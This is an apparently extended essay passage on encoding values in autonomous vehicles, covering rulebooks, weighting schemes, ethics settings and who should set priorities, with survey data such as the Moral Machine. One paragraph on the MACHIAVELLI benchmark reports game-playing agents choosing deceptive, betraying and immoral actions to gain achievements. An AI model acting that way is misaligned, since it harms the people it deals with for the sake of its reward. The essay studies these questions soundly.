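Even a framework with a fixed hierarchy can need this kind of extra number. In the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues, designers need one when they merge rules of equal rank. In one experiment, a car had to be in the left lane before a junction, but a stationary vehicle was in its way. One rule penalised changing lanes too near the junction, and another penalised turning away from the direction of the lane. The researchers ranked the two rules equally, multiplied one penalty by a constant and added the other. The car's path differed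 depending on whether the constant was zero or positive. If an authority declared two such rules equally important, someone would still have to choose the constant.

The conditional therefore has to include much more than the ranking. A complete version would be, "An agent that ranks law, comfort and time in that order, applies the ranking lexicographically, and gives these three actions these scores, would follow the cyclist." This is true whatever one values, because it is arithmetic. It doesn't predict what people will do, since a driver who sincerely puts the law first may still cross the line when late for a meeting. If the statement were about what a *rational* agent would do, it would include a view about how people ought to reason. It is neutral as a statement about what a defined procedure selects, but the person who supplied the ranking supplied only part of the condition.

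### Commitments in the list, the scores and the defaults

The rest of the "if" contains several more choices, starting with which values to include. If the developer leaves out the cyclist's comfort, the vehicle chooses the close pass under any ranking of the other two values, because that pass is both legal and fast. If the developer leaves out the law, the vehicle chooses the wide pass under any ranking. The ranking still matters only if the developer leaves out travel time, in which case the vehicle follows the cyclist if law comes first and passes widely if comfort does. A consultation that asked people to rank only law and time would therefore give them no influence over this manoeuvre.

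A designer also needs some idea of what counts as a moral value. Rakow and colleagues write that moral values express socially grounded expectations that vary by context. This is a sensible working assumption for people who plan to ask stakeholders what they expect, but it is contested in ethics. Anyone who thinks some things are wrong whatever a society expects would reject it.

Designers must also choose whose interests to model. Damm and colleagues define conflict between two agents and treat any others as part of the environment. If the two agents were the vehicle and an oncoming car, the cyclist would have no goals in the model, much like a moving obstacle. The vehicle could negotiate with someone else at the next step, but a designer still has to decide who it can negotiate with.

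The simulation by Suryana and colleagues gives a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist a third of the weight each, and leaves out the people queuing behind the vehicle. If the designers added one of those people, with the same wish to save time as the driver, and kept everyone's weight equal, the weight on saving time would rise from a third to a half. If they instead gave each type of interest an equal share, the length of the queue wouldn't matter. Whether the number of people who share an interest should affect its weight is a moral question, and choosing equal weights doesn't settle it.

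Then somebody has to turn each value into a score. Censi and colleagues describe three ways to score a breach of a 45 km/h speed limit. Suppose a vehicle could overtake either at 50 km/h, spending 12 seconds over the limit, or at 60 km/h, spending 6 seconds.

| What the score measures | 50 km/h for 12 seconds | 60 km/h for 6 seconds | Smaller violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the vehicle exceeded the limit | 1 | 1 | Neither |
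| Seconds over the limit | 12 | 6 | The faster overtake |
| Seconds over the limit × maximum excess speed | 60 | 90 | The slower overtake |

All three are consistent with the wording of the law, which forbids both overtakes. Censi and colleagues call the yes-or-no score naive because they assume that a vehicle may need to break a rule for a greater cause and should then break it as little as possible. That is good engineering, but it also implies that illegality comes in degrees. Suryana and colleagues make the same assumption when they have the policymaker's satisfaction fall gradually as the vehicle moves farther over the centre line, though they acknowledge that a police officer may regard compliance as all or nothing.

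Ties and gaps in the ranking leave further choices open. Censi and colleagues explain that leaving two rules unranked gives the implementer freedom over details that the people writing the specification don't care about. But people also leave rules unranked when they care a great deal and can't agree. At nuTonomy, developers resolve the remaining ambiguities until they have a complete ordering. If a city council split evenly on whether comfort or the law should come first and left the two unranked, an engineer would decide the order.

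Defaults work in a similar way. Setting equal weights is a decision, even if it doesn't look like one, and in the overtaking simulation it led to the pass with the smallest gap. Suryana and colleagues also included a balance function that treats equal weights as the ideal and more than halves every score if the driver's weight is 0.6 and the other two are 0.2 each. They did so because their framework serves the principle of meaningful human control, which requires that a system not structurally ignore any relevant person's reasons. They are open about this principle, which is plainly normative.

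The last choice is whether the vehicle may override its obligations. In the model of Rakow and colleagues, the vehicle can always disregard agent E, which stands for its moral and social obligations. This is reasonable as a description of driving, since any driver can ignore an obligation. But Rakow and colleagues add that a value-aligned agent need not put its moral goals first in every decision, which is a view about how much morality demands. Someone who agrees with Immanuel Kant that duty overrides every other aim would say the vehicle does wrong whenever it disregards a genuine duty in order to be punctual.

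How much this matters depends on the obligation. Rakow and colleagues suggest putting environmental concerns first for more than half the distance, which works for emissions because the damage depends on the total. A majority threshold works much less well for cyclists, because a vehicle that gives most of them enough room still frightens the rest, who gain nothing from the room it gave to others. A designer could require enough room for every cyclist, but would then be siding with the Kantian on that obligation.

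### Moral views that don't fit the machinery

A defender of neutrality could accept all of this and still maintain that people of any moral outlook can enter their own values, scores and rules. A serious argument for this view is that if a moral theory identifies a right option in every choice, one can describe the possible outcomes in great detail, including who did what and why, and then rank them so that the right option always comes first. Philosophers call this *consequentializing* a theory, because it turns even a theory of duties into a ranking of outcomes.

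Real frameworks describe outcomes in less detail. Censi and colleagues restrict their rules to actions and outcomes that an observer could measure, and exclude the internal states of the vehicle. Two vehicles that pass a cyclist on identical paths therefore get identical scores, even if one is programmed to save time and the other to intimidate cyclists. Dignum notes that virtue ethicists judge an action by its motive, while deontologists, who base ethics on duties, judge it by whether it accords with a rule. She concludes that software needs different representations and planning methods to reason according to each theory. Doubting that a vehicle has motives worth judging is also a position on which people disagree.

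Other frameworks exclude other views. Damm and colleagues treat each goal as either achieved or not and assign a number to every combination of goals, so any two combinations can be compared, even if they tie. Some people think that fright and illegality can't be measured against each other. This differs from a tie, which a slight improvement on either side would break. People who hold this view can express it in a rulebook but not in a table of numbers.

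In Suryana and colleagues' framework, someone who thinks impatience is no reason at all to break the law would naturally set the driver's weight to zero. The balance function then multiplies every path's score by zero, so the framework can't rank the paths. A weight just above zero might select the path this person wants, but the framework would treat their weights as badly unbalanced.

One could make the scores detailed enough to accommodate all these people. At the extreme, the scoring function would contain a complete moral theory, and the ranking would add nothing. The framework could then express any moral view, but only because someone had done the moral reasoning before using it.

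Gabriel argues against a related idea he calls the *simple thesis*, that engineers can first work out how to make an AI system act reliably on a set of values, then load whatever values people like. His doubt comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This resembles utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the greatest total happiness, so utilitarian values are probably easier to build into such a system than many of the alternatives.

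One alternative is satisficing, which requires only that people have enough of something. Another is a theory of rights, which forbids doing certain things to a person even for a large overall gain. Gabriel notes that the most promising way to build in rights is optimisation under constraints, but that this method requires somebody to specify the constraints fully in advance and tends to respect them only approximately. He concludes only that the methods used to build a system may influence which values people can put into it.

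His argument has less force when applied to hand-written driving rules. The clearance rule of Censi and colleagues gives a score of zero to any path that leaves more than a set distance, so it already expresses the idea of enough room. A top-ranked rule also works much like a constraint, but it isn't quite a right. If their rule against harming people adds up the kinetic energy transferred to everyone involved, it would let a vehicle injure one person to spare several others a slightly larger combined amount, a trade that rights are supposed to prevent. The designer could write a separate rule for each person, but would then have to rank the people or leave them unranked.

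The available data can also favour some values over others. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) takes up Gabriel's argument and points out that the data for different alignment targets vary in cost and reliability, which affects what is technically feasible. An autonomous vehicle can measure a passenger's delay exactly but has to estimate a cyclist's fright from distance, speed and the weather. A framework that accepts both values on equal terms may therefore still serve the passenger better. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, acknowledges that separating technical from normative questions is a convenient way to limit a paper's scope but says it obscures how they interact.

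The claim that a framework can express every reasonable moral view has another weakness, because deciding which views are reasonable requires a moral judgment. Nobody wants a vehicle to accept a ranking in which frightening cyclists is a goal, but excluding that ranking requires such a judgment, and a framework that accepted it would hardly be neutral towards cyclists. Still, some frameworks accommodate more views than others, and rulebooks accommodate more than a single table of weights. Gabriel calls the aim of including more views *value-open design* and thinks researchers may have to pursue it deliberately. It is a good aim, and a framework can make progress towards it without becoming neutral.

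### Turning every choice into a setting

Engineers can reply to most of these objections by letting the user make the disputed choices. The user could decide whether the combining rule is lexicographic or weighted, and could also set the list of values, the people represented, the scoring functions, the treatment of ties and whether the vehicle may ever override an obligation. Every moral choice would then be an input, and the framework would only calculate what follows from it.

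This reply has merit because it exposes choices that would otherwise stay in the code and lets a city notice that "law first" can mean two different things. But somebody must then choose the settings, including the default settings. Somebody must also choose which rules to offer. If the only options are lexicographic and weighted rules, people can't choose a minimum guarantee for each person with trade-offs above that level. Adding that option requires somebody to decide that the view behind it deserves a place.

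Settings can also depend on one another. Suryana and colleagues say that someone who wants strict compliance with regulations may have to adjust the balance function as well as the weights. A highway authority that moved only the "law" slider might therefore not get strict compliance, and it would need an engineer to explain why.

Software could instead learn the settings from people. Censi and colleagues suggest learning the minimum clearance from data, so that the car adapts to the local driving culture, while the safety rules keep the highest priority. In a town where drivers habitually squeeze past cyclists, the vehicle might then learn to do the same. Although the gap is measured from how people drive, making it the vehicle's standard is a normative decision.

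Gabriel argues that three families of learning methods all leave open the question of what the system should be aligned with. If software imitates a moral expert, someone has to choose the expert. If it infers values from large sets of data, someone has to choose the data and decide whether to exclude people who behave in clearly unethical ways. If an evolutionary process selects the most moral agents from a population, someone has to define "most moral".

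If the public is asked to choose, somebody must still decide whose views count and how to combine them, as Seth Baum has argued about social choice. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* makes the same point about procedures in general, observing that choosing any of them brings in further normative beliefs. Someone must therefore choose each setting, and the method of appointing that person is itself a setting that someone must choose.

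In practice, the regress stops when somebody decides, but some designs are more partisan than others. A developer could ship the framework without defaults and prevent the vehicle from starting until an authority had filled in every field, which would keep the developer from setting a city's priorities by accident. But a transport committee would then have to choose exponential decay rates and tie thresholds, and would probably ask the developer what other cities had entered. The developer would also still have chosen the fields and decided that this committee should fill them in.

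### Whether a vehicle can carry values at all

The claim that putting a framework in a vehicle commits nobody to a moral position is part of a long dispute about whether technology is neutral. The best-known example against neutrality comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who described how the planner Robert Moses built bridges in New York so low that public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods could not reach more affluent public spaces. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) uses this example to argue that artefacts can lock in values and relations of authority. It concludes that no technology used at scale is value-neutral, in the sense of leaving the balance of possible outcomes unchanged.

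Critics have questioned whether the story about Moses is accurate, though it works as a thought experiment even if it isn't. Gabriel and Ghazavi's conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A hard winter also changes which outcomes are likely for cyclists, and nobody would say that a winter has values. An opponent can agree that vehicles change what happens on the road and still deny that there is anything moral in the vehicles themselves.

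The philosopher Joseph Pitt is the best-known defender of the view that artefacts cannot embody values. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) reports his argument that a value is someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates what they do. On this account, a bridge has no values because it endorses nothing and makes no decisions. Its design may reveal racism, but that racism is the architect's. Pitt also argues that nobody can perceive values in an artefact, only matter.

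Swoboda and Lauwaert reply that hardly anyone thinks values are literally inside objects. They say a technology carries a value if its design gives good reason to expect that its effects will accord with that value. They also object that, by Pitt's own definition, values rank options and guide choices, so software that ranks options and acts on the result is unlike a bridge. Good behavior alone isn't enough for them. A cash machine that displays the correct balance doesn't qualify, because it has no representation of honesty. A vehicle that scores cyclists' comfort and uses the score to choose a path would seem to meet their standard.

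Swoboda and Lauwaert use evidence from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based adventure games in which other researchers had labelled the harmful actions. One agent was trained only to collect achievements in the games. A second version also had an "artificial conscience", a language model that scored the immorality of each possible action and made the agent less likely to choose the immoral ones. This version behaved better than the first in ten of thirteen categories, but worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the data used to train the conscience may not have clearly labelled white lies and lies by omission as wrong. If so, the agent's behaviour reflected the moral position of the people who labelled the data.

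The experiment shows that a design change can predictably change how ethically software behaves, as their definition requires. This result is less helpful to someone who rejects the definition, since Pitt could say that the values belong to the researchers who added the conscience. But it does undermine the idea that software without a moral component is neutral, because the agent without a conscience chose immoral actions whenever they were an effective way to progress. Similarly, a vehicle with no score for comfort would squeeze past every cyclist.

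Dignum presents the statement that "design is never value free" as the premise of value-sensitive design, a family of methods that puts human values at the centre of engineering. She doesn't defend it at length there, but she concludes from it that designers should identify the values and priorities at work and state them explicitly. In her view, even simple tools incorporate their engineers' values. The two philosophers writing in Issues in Science and Technology similarly hold that a driverless car encodes its developers' decisions about what counts as success at driving.

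Assessing the claim about vehicles in use doesn't require settling this dispute, because the moral commitment remains on either view. If Swoboda and Lauwaert are right, a vehicle that acts on a ranking carries values. If Pitt is right, only people have values, and the people who chose the ranking, the scores and the combining rule are responsible for those choices. Pitt's position may be less comfortable for a developer, because only people can be blamed.

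An engineer may think that a city has its priorities wrong and install them anyway, as a civil servant may carry out a policy that she voted against. The engineer is then committed only to the view that the city is entitled to decide this, and that its decision is within the limits of what a vehicle may do to people. If the city asked for vehicles that frighten cyclists off the road, she would presumably refuse, which would show where those limits lie. Censi and colleagues set such a limit by fixing human safety at the top of the hierarchy.

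So the framework can claim neutrality only for its conditional statements, and only when they specify everything that affects the result. Such statements are useful because people who disagree about cyclists can use the same calculations to see what difference their disagreement makes. A published framework and the tables above can be neutral in this way, but a vehicle in traffic can't, because it acts as though the "if" were settled. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) criticises the usual description of alignment, making AI act on human values, for not specifying what or whose values those should be. A request for "the city's priorities" leaves just as much open. An operator who asks the city only for a ranking still has to choose the scores and the combining rule, and those choices can send vehicles across the centre line in a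 city that put the law first.

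## Who is entitled to a say

An operator can ask a city for its priorities, but somebody has to speak for the city. Someone must therefore decide whose views count before anyone can collect them. When an autonomous vehicle is behind a cyclist, for example, the passenger wants to reach a meeting, the cyclist wants room, and the drivers in the queue want to get moving. The company that runs the vehicle also has views, and a taxi driver who expects to lose work to it might too.

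Political theorists mostly use two tests for who should have a say in a decision. Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests the decision affects should have a say. Under the *all-subjected principle*, the decision belongs to the people who have to live under its authority. The taxi driver passes the first test even if he never uses the road, but he fails the second because the vehicle's ranking doesn't oblige him to do anything. A resident who never leaves home passes the second because she lives under the council that licensed the service, although the service hardly affects her. A cyclist who commutes from the next town is harder to classify, because close passes affect her every morning and she has to obey the local traffic rules for twenty minutes a day, but she votes somewhere else.

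Both tests are hard to apply. A ranking directs software, so someone has to decide what it means for a person to be subject to it. The affected test gives almost everybody a small claim to a say, and it is partly circular. As the political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007, whom a decision affects depends on which options are open, and that depends on who is deciding. For example, oncoming drivers have a stake if the vehicle may cross the centre line, but almost none if it has to stay in its lane. A committee that assumed it would stay in its lane wouldn't invite them, so they would be absent when someone proposed the wide pass.

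Deciding who is entitled to a say is a case of the *boundary problem*, which the political theorist Frederick Whelan described in 1983. A group can't decide its own membership by vote, because it would first have to decide who may vote. In practice the convener chooses who takes part. Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Who Owns the Robot?*, wanted to hear from communities with little influence over robots that coach people's wellbeing. They chose visitors to a science festival, women at a computer science conference and humanities researchers, 22 people in all, at three events at the University of Cambridge. Each group is a reasonable choice, but people who never attend events at Cambridge had no chance to say that other groups should be included.

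A say can also vary in strength. A *voice* is a right to put one's case and get an answer. A *vote* counts towards the result whether or not anyone finds the voter's reasons persuasive. A *veto* lets its holder block a result that everyone else wants. If the cyclist, the highway authority and the passenger each had a veto, the cyclist would block the close pass, the authority would block the wide pass and the passenger would block the wait. With all three options blocked, the vehicle could only follow the default its developer set.

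Some people also have the power to leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called *exit*. A buyer who dislikes a car's priorities can choose a different car, but a cyclist can escape them only by staying off the road. That seems a good reason to give cyclists more of a formal say than buyers.

### The owner's setting and the case for a common one

Jason Millar, a philosopher and engineer, argued in 2014 that a car's owner should decide, using an example he called the tunnel problem. A child trips in front of a car at the mouth of a narrow tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar compared the car's designer to a doctor. A doctor who makes life-and-death decisions about treatment is being paternalistic, because those decisions belong to the patient. By the same reasoning, a designer shouldn't decide for the passenger.

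In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed a knob that the passenger could turn between altruism, impartiality and egoism. The car would weigh the passenger's life against other people's accordingly, and the manufacturer would be responsible for offering the choice and carrying it out. Such settings are called *personal ethics settings*. An everyday version might let passengers choose how much time to give up for a cyclist's comfort.

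The medical comparison fails because a patient who refuses treatment mainly risks her own life, whereas a passenger who turns the knob to egoism puts the risk on a child who had no say in the setting. Bracanović objects in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* that such a passenger uses other people merely as a means to survival, without any reason to think they would consent. He cites a poll by Millar in which 64% of participants would sacrifice a child to save themselves. A supporter of personal settings can fairly reply that the law could limit the knob's range, as it limits speed, but then somebody other than the owner would be making the most important choice.

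Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that owners themselves would be better off with a *mandatory ethics setting*, a single setting that the state imposes on every car. Pan (2022) gives an example in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their paper. Suppose one car carries two people and another carries one, a crash will kill everyone in one of the cars, and each car's software is equally likely to determine which. If both cars must minimise deaths, only the person travelling alone dies. If each car protects its own occupants, one or two people die with equal probability, an average of 1.5 deaths.

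The same assumptions give a payoff table for two owners, Ada and Ben, if each is equally likely to have the extra passenger. Each entry lists the expected deaths in Ada's car, then in Ben's, so lower numbers are better.

| | Ben's car minimises deaths | Ben's car protects its occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's car minimises deaths | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.25 |
| Ada's car protects its occupants | 0.25, 1.0 | 0.75, 0.75 |

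If Ben's car minimises deaths, Ada can cut her figure from 0.5 to 0.25 by choosing self-protection. If his car protects its occupants, she can cut hers from 1.0 to 0.75. Each of them therefore gains by choosing self-protection whatever the other does, but if both choose it, each ends up at 0.75 instead of 0.5. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Bracanović reports that Gogoll and Müller expect even well-meaning owners to switch to self-protection once they notice that selfish owners are taking advantage of them. Their remedy is a legal standard for manufacturers with the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

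The argument's most important assumption is that people are interchangeable. Suppose Ada and Ben care only about their own lives and always ride in their own cars. Each then dies in half of these crashes, whether both cars minimise deaths or both protect their occupants. Only the extra passenger benefits from the mandatory setting. That setting is in everyone's interest only if everyone is sometimes the extra passenger, or cares about that person as much as about themselves. The table doesn't include pedestrians who own no car, and Gogoll and Müller left open whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians.

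The argument also assumes that owners will choose selfishly, that the software can count the people and predict who will die, and that the mandatory setting won't put people off buying these cars. Finally, it assumes that the state will pick the setting that minimises deaths and that owners won't find a way round it.

Bracanović accepts that selfish settings would lead to more deaths, but he rejects the mandatory setting too. In his view, it takes a moral decision away from the individual and lets the state sacrifice some people for others. He compares it to the philosopher John Harris's survival lottery, in which a computer picks healthy people at random to be killed for their organs whenever this would save two or more patients. More people might survive, but everybody would live in fear. He argues that a majority vote wouldn't justify the setting, because majorities can be wrong. He proposes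 having no ethics setting, meaning no programmed rule for choosing one life over another.

This solution, whatever its merits in a crash, isn't available behind a cyclist, because the vehicle has to follow or pass. The prisoner's dilemma also fits this case poorly, because an owner who puts travel time first gains a few minutes while the cyclist, who has no setting to choose, bears the added risk. The case for a common rule is therefore simpler here, since it rests on harm to other people and doesn't require showing that owners would benefit. Owners can still choose whatever affects only the people inside, such as a gentler ride or a slower but more scenic route, but not the distance to the cyclist.

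### What people approve of and what they would buy

The evidence that owners would choose selfishly comes mainly from six online surveys of 1,928 US residents, whom Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each. They reported the results in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), which the journal Science published in 2016.

| Survey | Participants | What it asked | Result |
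|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number |
| 3 | 259 | How likely would you be to buy each kind of car, with a family member on board? | Median of 19 out of 100 for the car that minimises deaths, 50 for the one that protects passengers |
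| 4 | 267 | How would you share out 100 points among algorithms? | One that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for buying |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement stayed below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car under such a law? | Median likelihood of 21, against 59 without the law |

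People approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, and liked the idea of other people having them, but preferred not to buy one themselves. They also disliked the idea of regulation as a remedy. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might be necessary, but could lead to more deaths if it delayed the switch to cars that crash less often. They said that the large gap in the last survey reflected opinion when the issue was very new to the public, and might not persist. Participants were also stating intentions about a product that none of them could buy.

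Later results are mixed. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes et al., 2022) surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. In the UK, 55.3% wanted all cars to save the most lives, and 45.7% would choose that program for their own car. In Japan, the most popular choice was to save pedestrians, which 54.6% wanted for all cars and 56.9% for their own. The gap between what people wanted for all cars and for their own was much smaller than in the earlier US surveys. But when the researchers told people to imagine a young family member who would often be in the car, the share of UK participants who wanted a car that protects its occupants rose from 23.4% to 57%.

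Takaguchi and colleagues favour personal settings because any single setting made people less willing to buy. In the UK, 74% were likely to buy a driverless car before hearing about the programs, but only 47% if every car protected its occupants. The comparison doesn't quite test their conclusion, because the 74% hadn't been offered a choice of programs, and simply learning that a car's program might determine who dies could put buyers off. But about 77% were willing to buy under at least one of the three programs, which suggests that a choice would recover most of the lost sales.

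In *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, Sui (2023) found that 55.65% of 460 participants in China would design a car to sacrifice the few for the many, and 44.13% would buy one. Slightly fewer, 41.52%, would buy a car that put its owner first, while 77.39% would buy a hybrid. Like the owner-first car, the hybrid protects the owner whenever the choice is between the owner and pedestrians. It saves the greater number only when everyone at risk is a pedestrian, so its appeal may come largely from how it was described.

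Other experiments give more reason to doubt that owners would choose selfishly. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which most participants programmed their own car to save five pedestrians instead of the driver, although the risk of injury to each side affected the choice. In a game about a shared risk, reported in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups cooperated more when artificial agents played on people's behalf. These results don't show what people would do with their own money at stake and their own children in the car, but they make it unsafe to assume that every owner would set the knob to egoism.

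Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,006 US participants and 672 students to rate the challenges facing these vehicles. They rated whether to protect the passenger or the pedestrian as more important than any technical, legal or other ethical problem. Gill calls potential adopters the most critical stakeholder, which is true for sales, but being willing to buy a car gives a person no particular right to decide how close it drives to somebody else. Bonnefon and colleagues, who also had sales and regulation in mind, named consumers, manufacturers and government as the three groups that might decide, leaving out pedestrians and cyclists.

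### Companies and experts

Manufacturers and fleet operators have a good claim to a say because they know what their vehicles can do and have to answer for what goes wrong. If a city asked for a clearance that the sensors couldn't measure reliably, the company should be able to refuse. But passengers are the paying customers, so companies may favor them over other road users. Sui cites a remark by Mercedes-Benz that its cars would put their passengers' safety first in a collision. Gill describes such a statement without naming the carmaker, and adds that the company quickly denied it and promised to implement whatever solution proved legally acceptable.

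An operator's need for the city's goodwill may keep it from frightening cyclists where the city is watching, but probably less so on roads where nobody complains. The operator already has a kind of veto because it can decline to run the service, so it doesn't also need a vote on how much a cyclist's comfort matters.

Engineers and ethicists can offer knowledge that a public meeting may lack. They can point out that the ordering "law, then punctuality, then comfort" produces a close pass. Bracanović's worry about majorities applies to transport too. The German government appointed an ethics commission to draw up guidelines for automated driving. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, discusses the guidelines in Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, under the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

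Much the same is true of ethicists. Knowing the arguments about rights and welfare doesn't give a philosopher authority over how a town weighs travel time against fear. Experts can also misjudge which questions other people care about. According to Gill, many scholars and carmakers consider crash dilemmas a distraction, while the people who might buy the cars put them first. The experts may well be right, since people tend to overrate vivid dangers, but a panel of experts alone might have dropped the question without telling anyone why. Experts have a strong claim to be heard, and to publish their objections when they are overruled, but it is harder to see why their votes should count for more than anyone else's.

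### People outside the vehicle

The cyclist has a claim to a say because she bears the fright and some of the risk, gets none of the time saved, and never agreed to the terms of service. *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* similarly argues that companies must address wider society as well as their users, because people outside the car can also become victims of a crash.

One objection to giving road users a say is that they would demand unlimited caution, since the delays would fall on somebody else. Experiments give this some support. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) found in seven studies that people's judgments shift with the perspective they are asked to take. But the bias has limits. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* notes that most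 of Frank and colleagues' participants would sacrifice the passenger to save the pedestrian even when they imagined being the passenger. Since passengers are biased too, the sensible response is to include both sides.

Finding cyclists to include takes some care. Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, reanalysed a 2021 survey by Pittsburgh's transport department of more than 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists. They felt most comfortable sharing the road with autonomous vehicles where there was infrastructure for both walking and cycling. The analysis is fairly basic, but it shows that the survey mostly reached car owners. Of the 787 people in one breakdown, 740 owned a car and only 44 said they didn't. Car owners may judge a delay behind a cyclist differently from people who have no car.

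Cyclists are also a minority in most towns, so a vote may do little to protect them. A veto for a cycling organisation would protect them better, but it could hold up the entire ranking over one manoeuvre. A minimum passing distance that no later vote on priorities can reduce would give them much of the same protection. It would cover the matter where they have most to lose and leave the other priorities open to a vote.

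Residents have a broader claim. They live beside the same streets and travel on them for years, and they usually pass both the affected and the subjected test. They also know where schoolchildren cross and which bend floods. But they may shift problems elsewhere, for instance by insisting that vehicles drive slowly through their own street and make up the time in the next one. Commuters and people from neighbouring districts therefore need at least a voice. So do children, who can't vote and may be more affected than anyone by the speed chosen for a residential street.

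### People who drive for a living

*Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with nine drivers in the US, conducted between December 2019 and March 2020. Four drove trucks, and five, mostly students earning extra money, drove for Uber or Lyft. The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes, and the drivers could raise whatever they thought important.

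Many of their concerns would not come up in a survey about whom a car should hit. They worried about lost jobs. They also pointed out that a driver can step in or call the authorities when one passenger threatens another, and that some passengers want someone to talk to. One Uber driver described people running in front of his car and thought that pedestrians might not take into account that a car had no driver. A truck driver complained that robots now loaded her trailer and that she learned of their mistakes only at delivery.

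Dubljević and colleagues compare the drivers' answers with earlier research on experts, who had suggested that losing unsatisfying and unhealthy driving jobs could be good if other work was available. All nine drivers called their work a net positive, though one of the Uber drivers said doing it full-time would be "an unimaginable hell". Many of the truck drivers' frustrations came from not being consulted. One complained about "people sitting there making rules like that, who have never been in the truck".

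Nine interviews can show that a concern exists, but not how common it is. A more basic objection, which is partly right, is that drivers have an interest in stopping the technology, and that their jobs have nothing to do with whether comfort should rank above travel time. A lost job is a reason to be heard on whether and how fast a city licenses driverless services, and a seat on a committee about overtaking wouldn't make up for it. But drivers also know how people behave around vehicles, which bears directly on that ranking. They weren't all hostile, and one Uber driver said he couldn't wait for cars to become fully autonomous. It seems about right to give drivers a say in both licensing and the ranking, without a veto over either.

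### Elected authorities

Someone has to combine the stakeholders' views into one ranking of priorities, and an elected authority has the best claim to do it. It can weigh cyclists' interests against passengers' without belonging to either group, and voters can remove it if they dislike the result. Its powers over vehicles are a separate legal question, but a common ethics setting of the kind Gogoll and Müller want would certainly need a public body to enforce it.

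Elected bodies may still do the job badly. Legislators can leave out the hard parts, and *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* criticises Germany's law for doing so. The law forbids vehicles to take personal characteristics into account when a risk to life is unavoidable, but doesn't define them. A council may also favour car owners because there are more of them. And the participants in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues didn't want the government to impose self-sacrificing cars. Without a public decision, though, the company decides, and neither the cyclist nor the passenger can vote it out.

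Giving the decision to an existing council also stops the regress in the boundary problem, because the council's electorate is already fixed. But people drew its boundaries for other purposes, and the cyclist from the next town still can't vote. The council can hear her views anyway, and set a passing distance that protects her. It can also publish the list of people it intends to consult before the consultation starts, and let anyone left out argue for a place. Publishing the list and hearing objections would work equally well if the council handed the discussion to residents picked by lottery, since somebody still has to decide who is eligible for the draw.

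## Surveys and votes as a way to set priorities

After a council decides whose views count, it has to find out what those views are. If it asks a few hundred residents what an autonomous vehicle should do behind a cyclist, they will disagree, and their answers won't cover every road the vehicle uses. Some researchers try to solve both problems by collecting people's judgments about particular cases and fitting a model that predicts how each person or group would judge other cases. They then combine the models by a rule such as a vote or an average, a step economists call *aggregation*.

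In the cyclist example, a resident would see pairs of manoeuvres and choose one from each pair. If she would accept a 20-second delay to spare the cyclist a close pass, but not a two-minute delay, the software can estimate her limit and predict whether she would accept 60 seconds. She judges specific manoeuvres, so she doesn't have to rank comfort and punctuality in the abstract.

### The Moral Machine

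The largest collection of such judgments comes from the Moral Machine, a website that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. It asked visitors whom an autonomous vehicle should kill in a crash when it couldn't save everyone. The team included the three researchers behind the earlier surveys on sacrificing passengers. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

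Each visitor saw pictures of two possible outcomes of a fatal accident that a car couldn't avoid. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Each group had between one and five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that included a pregnant woman, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred.

Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 were split evenly among gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The website also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. That made nine factors and about 26 million possible scenarios.

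Because the website varied the factors at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. They compared how often visitors spared characters with and without a given feature, averaging over the other factors. For age, the difference was 49 percentage points, which means visitors spared the younger group over the older about three times in four. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They moderately preferred to spare people who were crossing legally, and only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers.

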